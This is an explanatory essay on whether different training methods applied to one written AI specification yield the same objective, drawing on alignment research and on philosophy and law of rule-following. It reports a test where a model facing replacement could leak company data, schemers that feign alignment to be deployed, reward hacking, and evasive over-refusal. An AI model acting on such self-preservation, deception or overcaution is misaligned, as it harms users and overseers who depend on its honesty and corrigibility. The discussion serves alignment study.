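# Whether different training methods can pursue the same specified AI objective

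## How a written set of values becomes a trained model

AI developers increasingly write specifications, which are documents that describe the values or behaviour they want a model to have. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec. To train a model to follow a specification, developers have to turn it into training material, such as example conversations or judgements about which of two answers is better, and they can choose among several training procedures. If two procedures start from the same specification and produce models that follow it about equally well, it is not obvious whether those models have the same objective.

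*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a model on the same specification, which describes how a model should regard its own replacement. The researchers used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained one version on example conversations in which an assistant reasons its way to behaviour that fits the specification. They trained the other on a large collection of synthetic documents about the specification, and then on example conversations. They tested both versions as email agents at a fictional company. In the test, the agent learns from its messages that it may be replaced, and it has an opportunity to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking the company's data. With the largest amounts of example data, both versions almost never did such harm.

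A model might leave the data alone because it gives little weight to its own survival, which is roughly what the specification's writers hoped for. Or it might have learned to recognise scenarios like this one and behave well in them. Either kind of model would get the same score on the email task. Li and colleagues note that scores on this test had reached their ceiling, and they call for harder tests.

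The word "objective" has two meanings here. The training objective is the mathematical quantity that a training procedure maximises or minimises, and the procedure's designers can write it down. The learned objective is what the trained model aims at, so far as it aims at anything. It may differ from the training objective, and nobody can determine it by reading the training code.

### From idea to training signal

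Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, divides setting a target for a model into three steps. Developers start with a high-level idea, such as helpfulness or obedience, which they and their colleagues understand roughly. They then write a detailed specification, removing as much ambiguity as they can, so that the wider society can debate its merits. Finally, they translate the specification into a "trainable encoding", Juggins's term for a format that the training process can use. Juggins regards the encoding as the last point of human influence over the target, since everything after it could in principle run automatically.

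The encoding supplies the training signal, which consists of the demonstrations, comparisons, rewards or documents that the training procedure uses, all derived from the specification. To produce this signal, someone or something has to interpret the specification and apply it to particular cases. The interpreter may be a paid rater, or a language model with one sentence of the specification in its prompt. Training methods differ largely in who or what interprets the specification and at what stage.

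Juggins concedes that the line between the encoding and the rest of training is fuzzy. The general text a model is trained on first will affect what it later learns from ranked answers, though nobody chose the text for that purpose. Juggins counts only the information that developers explicitly supply to guide the model, because otherwise the entire training process would become part of the target. In that case, two different methods could never share a target, by definition.

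In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its document "an interface, not an implementation". It leaves out training recipes because they may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. In *Lecture 13* of a course on training language models after their initial pretraining, Lambert describes the principles in Anthropic's original constitution as inputs to training, so the model's final behaviour depends on how the process uses them, whereas a model spec states the intended output. Lambert also thinks the two approaches are converging. However, OpenAI still writes the Model Spec mainly for people, while Anthropic writes its current constitution mainly for Claude.

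### Learning from demonstrations and human comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. This mapping from prompts to probabilities is called a policy, and every training method changes those probabilities.

The most direct way to train a model on a written set of values is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts and good responses, then train the model to be more likely to produce those responses. Whoever writes or selects the responses interprets the specification, and the model is trained only on the results. If a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the example response declines, that refusal fits a concern for privacy and a reluctance to break the law, but also a habit of refusing whenever the word "hack" appears. Li and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity is one reason training on demonstrations can fail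 in unfamiliar situations, especially when developers want the model to learn a complex principle.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons, which are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual version, which starts with a model that has already gone through SFT. The model produces pairs of answers to prompts, and people mark the answer they prefer in each pair. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. Finally, the first model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to produce higher-scoring answers. If there is a specification, the raters interpret it, and the reward model generalises from their choices to answers they never saw.

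The reward model's score is a measurable proxy for what the specification requires, and it matches the specification only in some cases. To limit how far the policy goes in raising that score, developers usually penalize it for moving its probabilities away from those of the reference model, a fixed copy of the model from which preference training began. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and a number called beta sets its strength. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

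Anthropic made early and influential use of RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers didn't write a specification of "helpful" and "harmless", and let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. The workers chatted with models and chose between two replies at each turn. At one stage, roughly twenty people produced about 80% of the data. When the researchers later labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In practice, the project relied on the crowdworkers' understanding of the two words, which Anthropic's own staff only partly shared.

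Bai and colleagues also found that the proxy stopped tracking its target. They split their comparisons into halves and fitted a separate reward model to each, then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two sets of scores agreed early in training. After about 150,000 training samples, scores from the reward model used for training became higher than those from the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the training model's quirks. The KL penalty, whose strength the team had set at 0.001 and which they thought might be unnecessary, probably did little to prevent this. Two projects can both describe their method as RLHF with a KL penalty but constrain their policies to very different degrees.

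Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. For each pair, training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model, with larger adjustments for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The policy serves as its own reward model, implicitly assigning a higher reward to an answer the more probable it has made that answer relative to the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that this builds in the KL penalty without a separate term. As in RLHF, the interpreters are whoever labelled the pairs. Unlike in RLHF, the policy does not write new answers for grading during training and learns only from the pairs already in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless present DPO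 as optimising the same objective as RLHF, based on a mathematical argument that has its own assumptions.

### Replacing the raters with written principles

Later in 2022, a largely overlapping Anthropic team encoded the same goal, a helpful and harmless assistant, in a different way. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness. For harmlessness, the team wrote short principles in plain English, and a language model applied them.

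In the first of two stages, the researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as the request about the neighbour's wifi. The model typically gives them. The researchers then instruct it to criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. They repeat this several times, drawing a principle again at each step. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers produces a new model. In the second stage, the new model writes pairs of answers to harmful prompts. A separate feedback model receives each pair as a multiple-choice question, again with a randomly drawn principle, and the probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label. The researchers mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, fitted a reward model to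 the mixture, and then proceeded as in ordinary RLHF.

A language model now interprets harmlessness in place of the crowdworkers, using one principle at a time. People still wrote the principles (in a "fairly ad hoc" way, by the team's account) and the worked examples that showed the models how to apply them.

The two encodings produced assistants that handled sensitive questions differently. The assistant trained on human comparisons was often evasive and gave stock refusals, while the constitutional one almost never did this and usually explained its objection. Bai and colleagues trace the difference to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, such as "I can't answer that." The format of the earlier task also contributed. Workers trying to provoke the model had chosen the *more* harmful of two replies, so the data contained examples of what to avoid but little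 about what a thoughtful reply to a bad request would look like.

The encoding may not fully explain why one idea gave two results, because the idea itself had changed slightly. By the second project, the team had made non-evasiveness an explicit goal. Written principles also did not remove the problem of proxies. With too much training, the constitutional models became overly harsh or added boilerplate reassurance, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers responded in part by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction.

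### Putting the text into the model

In constitutional AI, the principles shape the labels, but the final model never has to learn the principles themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method meant to teach a model its written policy directly. The company developed it for its o-series of reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant part of its safety specification in the model's instructions, gives the model prompts that call for a safety judgement, and collects its reasoning and answers. A reward model with access to the specification filters out the poor ones. OpenAI then deletes the specification from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it.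 Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from the same reward model.

Here a reasoning model interprets the document when it writes the training examples, and a reward model interprets it again when it grades them. The finished model interprets it a third time when it reasons about each new request. OpenAI argues that models trained with earlier methods had to infer the intended behaviour from labelled examples, and that a model taught the standard directly should be better at judging where the limits lie.

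Another option is to teach the specification as subject matter. Li and colleagues call their version model spec midtraining, because it comes between pretraining, where a model learns from a large body of general text, and fine-tuning. They train the model on varied synthetic documents that discuss what the specification contains and the reasons behind it, then fine-tune it on demonstrations as usual. Whatever writes the documents interprets the specification first, and the model interprets it further when it connects what it learned from them with the behaviour in the demonstrations. The documents can change which values the model learns from the same demonstrations.

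Developers of commercial models can combine these methods. When Anthropic announced Claude's current constitution in January 2026, it said it uses the document at several stages of training. Claude generates much of the material that future versions can train on: texts that help a model learn the constitution, conversations to which it is relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses. An earlier Claude model therefore interprets the constitution for each of these four kinds of data. OpenAI likewise says that no single method teaches everything in the Model Spec, because instruction-following, safety boundaries and personality often need different techniques and fail in different ways.

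### Measuring how well a model follows its specification

Fidelity is how closely a trained model's behaviour matches the specification on a stated set of cases. The definition specifies a set of cases because nobody can check a model on every possible prompt. OpenAI, for example, designed its Model Spec Evals to cover as many of the spec's assertions as possible with a small number of representative scenarios. A high score means that the model behaved as intended in those scenarios, according to the grader.

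The instructions given to graders can matter as much as the prompts. In their first project, Bai and colleagues asked raters only which reply was more harmless. For constitutional AI, they told raters to prefer a reply that engaged with the request over one that dodged it if both were equally harmless. The measured gap in harmlessness between assistants trained only for helpfulness and those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness became much smaller. The team attributes this mainly to the new instructions, although it had also changed its supplier of raters.

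Two models with equal fidelity on one set of cases can therefore behave differently on another, and the risk is greatest on cases unlike those used in training. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave in unintended ways when the situation changes. It lists this among several reasons its production models do not fully reflect the Model Spec. Training may also lag behind a revision of the document or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and no training process covers every situation users will create.

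Most of these are forms of partial implementation, in which training captures only some of what a specification requires or stops short of its optimum. The result also depends on how hard the developer tries to follow the specification. Lambert points out that one organisation may work hard to follow a mediocre specification while another barely follows an excellent one, and that outsiders have little way to tell the two cases apart.

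The gap between the document and the model also reopens whenever the document changes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text and that it is exploring new training methods to help them internalise it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which cites Reuters (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026).

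## What it could mean for two methods to pursue the same objective

Two training methods can share a training objective, or produce models that share a learned objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain the difference with a bottle cap. The cap has a purpose because its designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in, but it has no goal of its own because it doesn't search for anything.

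Many neural networks are products of optimization but not optimizers themselves. Training selects an image classifier for its low error rate, but the classifier generally just sorts images. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. If training produces such a system, they call it a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. (They chose *mesa*, Greek for "below", as the opposite of *meta*.) The mesa-objective is whatever internal objective happened to perform well in training, not one that programmers wrote, so it is a learned objective in the strictest sense.

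Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioral objective, which is the objective a perfect observer would infer from everything the system does. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, though it may be as trivial as a bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

### Five tests of sameness

Several different claims can hide behind the words "same objective". The table puts them in order, roughly from weak to strong.

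| Test | Two methods pass if | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Same document | developers derived both training signals from one specification | the developers' records |
| Same training objective | both procedures optimise the same quantity, or quantities with the same optimum | the formulas and the data |
| Same behaviour on tested cases | the two models respond alike to every case in a stated set | the models' outputs |
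| Same behaviour on all cases | the two models respond alike to every possible prompt | more outputs than anyone can collect |
| Same learned objective | the two models aim at the same thing | the models' internal workings |

The two stages of constitutional AI use the same written principles but have different training objectives. The first makes rewritten answers more probable, and the second raises a reward model's score. These objectives can have different optima even if both training signals reflect the principles accurately. Suppose a specification allows a model to decline a request either briefly or with an explanation. The people writing demonstrations explain 60% of their refusals, and graders slightly prefer explanations. A model that fits the demonstrations perfectly will explain 60% of its refusals, while one that perfectly maximises the graders' score, with no KL penalty, will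 explain all of them.

A shared training objective doesn't guarantee shared behaviour either, because an optimum only describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. If two teams run RLHF with the same reward model, penalty and prompts, but one stops after a tenth of the training, its model will still give many answers that the longer run has trained away. The mathematical argument that links DPO to RLHF is also about the end point.

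Models can also match on every tested case and differ elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that developers reward for reaching doors in a maze where all the doors happen to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will behave identically there. If the developers then paint the doors blue and scatter other red objects around, the first agent will go to the doors and the second to the red objects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case, in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right.

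Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply the same idea to a coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests and pleasing a reward model. They describe three kinds of motivation that would earn the maximum reward:

- A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself, or something closely tied to surviving the training process.
- A schemer has some long-term goal and plays along so that developers will deploy it.
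- A "kludge" is a bundle of narrower motives, such as passing tests and flattering the grader, whose combined effect is a high score.

All three would behave the same way in training, but Mallen stresses in a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, that they could lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. If the reward is flawed, a model that wants only what its developers intended scores worse than any of them, because it passes up the points available from faulty tests. This is a theoretical argument about what training would favour, and Mallen acknowledges that it leaves out how a model's motives might change as it reflects on them.

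Suppose two models behave alike on every possible prompt. One searches for the answer that would leave the user best informed. The other looks up the first model's answers in an enormous table. Only the first has an objective under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure.

Some researchers would say that the searcher and the table have the same goal, because an observer may attribute a goal to a system whenever that helps to explain and predict what it does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts behavioural accounts like this one with mechanistic accounts, on which a goal corresponds to a distinct state inside the model. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

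*Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) gives a mechanistic definition of goals that is looser than Hubinger and colleagues'. A model's goals are its internal representations of the features of outcomes that correlate strongly with how highly the model values each outcome. A goal is final if the correlation remains after controlling for other features, and instrumental if it mostly disappears. Under this definition, two models would share a learned objective if they had the same final goals. A model that never estimates the value of outcomes, even implicitly, would have no goals, so it could be neither aligned nor misaligned.

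If developers never change the two models again, the disagreement matters little in practice, because models that behave identically have the same effects. It matters more if training continues. Ngo points out that some goals might shift after a little new feedback while others persist through many corrections, so two models that behave alike now might respond differently to further training.

It may also be unclear whether to compare the aims of the assistant or those of the underlying network. Anthropic has proposed a "persona selection model", in which a language model resembles an author who can simulate many characters, including the assistant that users talk to. Two methods could produce the same assistant in networks that differ in when they switch to other characters.

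Two methods can pass a stronger test of whether they pursue the same objective and still fail a weaker one. Two chess players may both want to win, but the less skilled player will make different moves. Two developers could also start from differently worded documents and produce models that behave identically. Anyone who says that two methods pursue the same objective therefore needs to say which test they mean.

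### Equal scores with different mistakes

The table omits fidelity scores because two models can have equal fidelity and still behave differently, even on the tested cases. Suppose developers test two models on 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as whether a specification permits a certain reply, and each model gets 50 wrong. If they get the same 50 wrong, they agree on all 1,000, because each case has only one wrong answer. If they share no errors, they disagree on the 100 cases that one of them got wrong and agree on the other 900.

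Two models would agree on about 905 cases by chance alone. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and both are wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.05, which add up to 0.905. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study comparing vision models with people, gives the same figure and argues that raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy. A standard correction subtracts the expected agreement from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible difference, which here is 1 − 0.905. The result is 1 if the two models share all their errors, about 0.47 if they share half of them, and slightly below zero if they share none.

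The correction works well for yes-or-no questions, but when there are more possible answers, two models can both be wrong in different ways. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out that two models that always gave wrong answers, but never the same ones, would get a perfect score for consistency. Their measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability a model gives to each option. This kind of disagreement is likely to be common with specifications, since one model might break a rule on medical advice by refusing to help and another by being overconfident.

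Language models make the same errors more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for whether the same company had made them. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed.

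These were mostly knowledge questions, so the results don't show how often models make the same mistakes about values, but they do show that similar behaviour is weak evidence of a shared method. Shared errors can also distort fidelity scores when a language model does the grading. Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks an answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate. Two training methods might therefore get equal fidelity scores partly because one produced a model more like the judge. Goel and colleagues want developers to publish results for each test item along with the averages, which would at least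 let others check whether two models fail in the same places.

### Whether the target can be separated from the method

The idea that different methods can pursue the same objective assumes that developers can choose a target first and a way of reaching it afterwards. People usually think about goals this way. For example, two people can plan to reach the same town, one by train and one by car. Juggins says it is normal to divide alignment similarly, into the technical problem of how to give an AI any particular values and the political or philosophical problem of which values to choose.

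Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has defended treating the technical problem as distinct. *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the world. Diamond is a deliberately simple target, so almost all of the difficulty lies in getting an AI to pursue it. Soares complains that people respond with training schemes that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. Soares thinks these do little to explain how to make an AI pursue any single objective cleanly.

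The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, doubts that method and objective can be separated so cleanly. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), he argues that most technologies are not "value agnostic", and that some ways of building AI suit some moral theories better than others. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise reward over time under uncertainty, which resembles a utilitarian trying to maximise happiness. Rights and absolute prohibitions fit less easily into that framework. A Kantian agent would have to ask whether its reasons for acting could apply universally, which is harder still to express as a reward. Virtue ethics depends so much on context that it might be better taught through examples of good conduct. Developers who choose a method without thinking about values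 may therefore rule some values out.

Gabriel concedes that much of this is conjecture, since nobody had really tried to build complete utilitarian or Kantian agents. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, objects that an agent maximising happiness might discover rules and virtues for itself, because they make happiness easier to achieve. Gabriel doubts that this would lead to a morality based on rights, because it is hard to give adequate weight to human dignity, for example, if it matters only as a means to happiness.

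Since then, developers have found ways to base rewards on written rules, as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment. Reinforcement learning can therefore include prohibitions, but they may end up working as penalties that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Suppose a model loses 10 points for revealing a confidence, and the benefit to the user is never worth more than 8 points in the cases tested. A model that maximises its score will keep every confidence in the test, but will reveal one when the benefit is worth 12. A model with a true prohibition would behave identically in the test but would still keep the confidence in the last case. Gabriel's argument therefore gives a reason to expect that some methods will miss certain targets in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, but it doesn't show that two methods can never reach the same target. It also assumes that a model takes on the form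 of the procedure that trained it, whereas a procedure that maximises reward might produce a model that keeps confidences out of habit, without weighing anything.

Juggins finds the division unsatisfying for a different reason. Some targets are more practical than others, so the choice of values already depends on the available methods. Juggins argues that in Anthropic's early RLHF project, which had no written specification, the "how" ultimately defined the "what".

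This can't be entirely right, even for that project. If the encoding fully defined the target, a model that fitted the encoding could never miss the target. But Bai and colleagues regarded their assistant's evasiveness as a fault, although it reflected what the crowdworkers had rewarded, so they must have had an idea of a good assistant that was independent of the ratings. Juggins's point is strongest where a specification is short or absent, because the method has to supply more of the content when the specification is less detailed.

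### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues divide the problem differently. Outer alignment means making the training objective match what the programmers intend. Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the training objective. This distinction suggests that two methods should produce models with the same aim if both training objectives capture the specification and the models adopt those objectives.

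However, researchers disagree about how to distinguish outer failures from inner ones. Ngo's first test applies when a model acts competently but undesirably in a new environment. The failure is outer if the original reward function would give that behaviour a high score, and inner if it would give a low one. But there may be several reasonable ways to extend a reward function to an unfamiliar environment. In the maze, a program that checks for doors still gives a definite score when the doors turn blue, but a human grader may have no definite score for something far outside their experience. Ngo therefore also suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. The failure is outer if correcting a few of them would have been enough, and inner if the model's tendency to generalise badly was too strong for any reasonable change to overcome.

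*"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* distinguishes inner from outer failures differently. It argues that if training successfully optimises its objective, any failure to carry good behaviour over from training to deployment is an outer failure. It compares training to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success. On this account, birth control is an outer failure and masturbation is an inner one.

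Alex Turner rejects the plan that the division suggests in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He compares a loss function, the quantity that training minimises, to a chisel. It shapes a network through a series of small changes and doesn't have to resemble the result, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the finished statue. For example, a trainer can teach a dog to stand on its hind legs by first rewarding it for lifting its front paws, even though the trainer doesn't value lifted paws.

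Turner also thinks that inner alignment, as usually described, would be undesirable. Suppose developers want an AI to produce diamonds, and they score its plans by how many diamonds an evaluator expects. An AI that fully adopted this objective would care about high scores, so if it could fool the evaluator, it would have no reason to prefer real diamonds. Turner's main evidence that values can form differently comes from people. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to save friends is not maximising the activity of the brain's reward system, although that system helped shape the soldier's loyalty.

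If Turner is right, two models might learn similar values from different losses, or different values from the same loss if the updates came in a different order. Proving that two training methods share an optimum would then not be enough to show that they produce the same learned objective, since they can take different routes to that optimum.

One reply is that the simpler picture is still useful. Turner reports that the alignment researcher Rohin Shah compares it to Newtonian mechanics, and the chisel view to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason about. Another reply is that training sometimes does produce a model that pursues reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* considers an agent in an environment that occasionally switches. The training algorithm contains no model of the environment, but it can produce a network whose internal algorithm estimates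 the probability of a switch and, after enough failures, changes the agent's behaviour to maximise reward.

The evidence from large models is less clear. In December 2025, Turner's *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argued that the misbehaviour seen so far was almost entirely specification gaming, in which a model exploits gaps in what its developers asked for. A model can learn to do that without choosing its actions because they bring reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) reports early signs of motivations that resemble reward-seeking. Turner's objection is compatible with this, since it claims only that models needn't seek reward.

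In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares (2023) also objects to the term "goal misgeneralization", which researchers often use for cases like the coin, in which a model performs well in training and then competently pursues something else. Soares says the term covers two different kinds of failure. One AI might care about "making people happy" but have a concept of happiness that allows it to lock everyone up and drug them. Another might never have aimed at happiness, but have several unrelated drives that happened to balance out as pleasant behaviour in training. Soares thinks "misgeneralization" fits the second AI especially badly. Similarly, primates that invented condoms didn't misapply a concept of genetic fitness, because they were never pursuing such a concept.

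Steven Byrnes replies that "generalization" can just mean that a system trained in some situations then acts in others, and that the "mis" expresses the programmer's judgement, as when someone says that their software did the wrong thing. Another commenter says that the behavioural goal, which an observer uses to predict the system, is what misgeneralizes, so using the term implies nothing about what is inside the system. A third sees only a difference of degree between an AI with one clean but mistaken goal and an AI with a bundle of drives, since both ended up with the wrong goal.

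Byrnes's usage is adequate for describing behaviour, but Soares's distinction matters when developers decide what to fix. If one method has given a model a slightly wrong concept of honesty, examples of difficult cases might correct it. If another method has produced a balance of unrelated habits that looks like honesty, the same examples might only adjust the balance. Asking the two models what honesty means would not help either, since both might explain the specification perfectly while acting on something else. Soares expects capable AI systems to understand what people mean by such words, and regards getting them to care as a separate problem.

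## Why the same words can specify different things

Two training methods pass the easiest test of sharing an objective if developers derived both training signals from the same document. Even that test assumes the document means the same thing to every reader. Someone has to apply its general words to particular conversations, and two careful readers may apply them differently. Philosophers and legal theorists were arguing about this problem long before anyone wrote a specification for an AI system.

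### Continuing a series

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher training a pupil to write number series. When told "+2", the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and the teacher checks the work up to 1000. When asked to continue, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but the pupil insists on having continued in the same way. This pupil naturally took the order to mean adding 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000.

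Everything the teacher checked fits both readings. The teacher can say that the order meant adding two every time, but was not thinking of the step from 1000 to 1002 when giving it. The teacher may have had a general instruction in mind, such as "always write the next number but one", but that is another sentence the pupil could take in an unexpected way.

Saul Kripke developed this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, Kripke asks readers to suppose that they have never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, "quus". The philosopher Ted Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, sets out its definition:

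- x quus y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Addition and quus both give 50 for 20 and 30, and both give 112 for 56 and 56. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. The sceptic grants the reader perfect knowledge of their own past behaviour and state of mind, and asks which fact about the reader makes it true that they meant addition rather than quus.

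One candidate is that the reader was disposed to answer 125 if asked. Kripke raises three problems. First, some numbers are too large for anyone to add in a lifetime, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. Second, people make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if dispositions fixed meaning, they would be correctly answering a different question. Third, a meaning is supposed to settle what a person should answer, but a disposition settles only what they will answer.

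In reply to the first problem, Simon Blackburn argues that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never occur. A fragile glass would break if dropped on Alpha Centauri, for example, even though nobody will ever drop it there. Paul Boghossian objects that it would still be the same glass there, while a person who could add the largest numbers would need something like a brain the size of the universe.

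Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that he presented the argument without endorsing it. Even if the argument fails, a finite list of past applications is logically compatible with more than one rule. Some of those rules can still be more reasonable than others, and people can still agree in practice. Wittgenstein remarks that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule.

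Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" raises a related problem about evidence. An object is grue if it is green before a chosen time and blue afterwards. If that time is next New Year's Day, every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", but the two generalisations predict different colours for next year. Goodman asks which generalisation past observations support, while Kripke's sceptic grants the reader all the relevant evidence and still asks what the word meant. Grue shows that counting the observations that fit a generalisation is not enough to justify it, but leaves open whether something else, such as simplicity, favours "green".

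### Vehicles in the park

Legal disputes about rules usually involve ordinary words. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, discusses a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart concludes that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Brian Bix (1991) traces this idea to Wittgenstein and Friedrich Waismann. Hart later described language as having an "open texture".

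In the penumbra, logic cannot settle whether the word applies, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding. Hart did not think such decisions had to be arbitrary. In an example from *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024), the rule might exclude bicycles but allow tricycles if there is evidence that the town council wanted to prevent high-speed accidents.

Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in the same year, thought the difficulty extended even to clear cases. Suppose a group wants to mount a military truck in the park as a memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, but the council probably did not mean to keep out memorials. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller used this example to argue that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. *Revisiting Hart v. Fuller* (Tamanaha, 2008) observes that most legal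 theorists seem to side with Hart.

Hart's claim is much weaker than the sceptic's. He argues that people could not communicate unless general words had some standard instances that nobody doubted. But the example does not show how large the settled core is for other words. Caputo thinks the problem becomes much worse when a rule moves from concrete things like vehicles to abstractions like justice, helpfulness or bias, the kind of words that AI specifications tend to contain.

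### Principles and decided cases

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies these legal theories to constitutional AI, in which a language model uses written principles to judge answers. Caputo argues that the method leaves the meaning of the principles indeterminate. A developer who tells a model to be just has told it little more than to follow whatever sense of "just" it picked up from its original training text.

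In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers replaced a detailed constitution with a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is "good for humanity". They warned that this leaves the AI system to interpret the phrase, and that the interpretation will depend on culture and probably vary by language and era. The model still behaved fairly well, and was better at detecting harmfulness than a model trained with RLHF. More specific principles gave the researchers finer control over particular behaviours. A vague principle can work, but developers may have trouble predicting how a model trained on it will behave in a new situation.

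Longer definitions help only up to a point. Caputo quotes Hart's remark that canons of interpretation, the guidelines judges use for reading statutes, are also general rules in general words, so they need interpretation too. Caputo instead proposes pairing each principle with decided cases. People from varied backgrounds would judge how a principle such as fairness applies in many situations, and the model would learn from their decisions as well as from the principle. In some cases principles would conflict, and the decisions would teach the model which should prevail.

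In the 2024 version of the proposal, members of the public help choose the principles. When someone selects a principle, a language model generates examples of how it applies, and the person marks the ones that match their understanding of it. People who chose different principles may still agree about a case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements" and sees them as a way for people with different values to live under the same law.

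Researchers at the University of Washington have built something similar. They collected legal questions from a Reddit forum and existing case studies, and asked legal experts how an AI system should respond and what would change their minds. The experts mentioned features such as the user's location and whether vulnerable people were involved. A language model then varied these features to generate new cases for the public to judge. When Caputo described the project, nobody had yet trained a language model on the collection.

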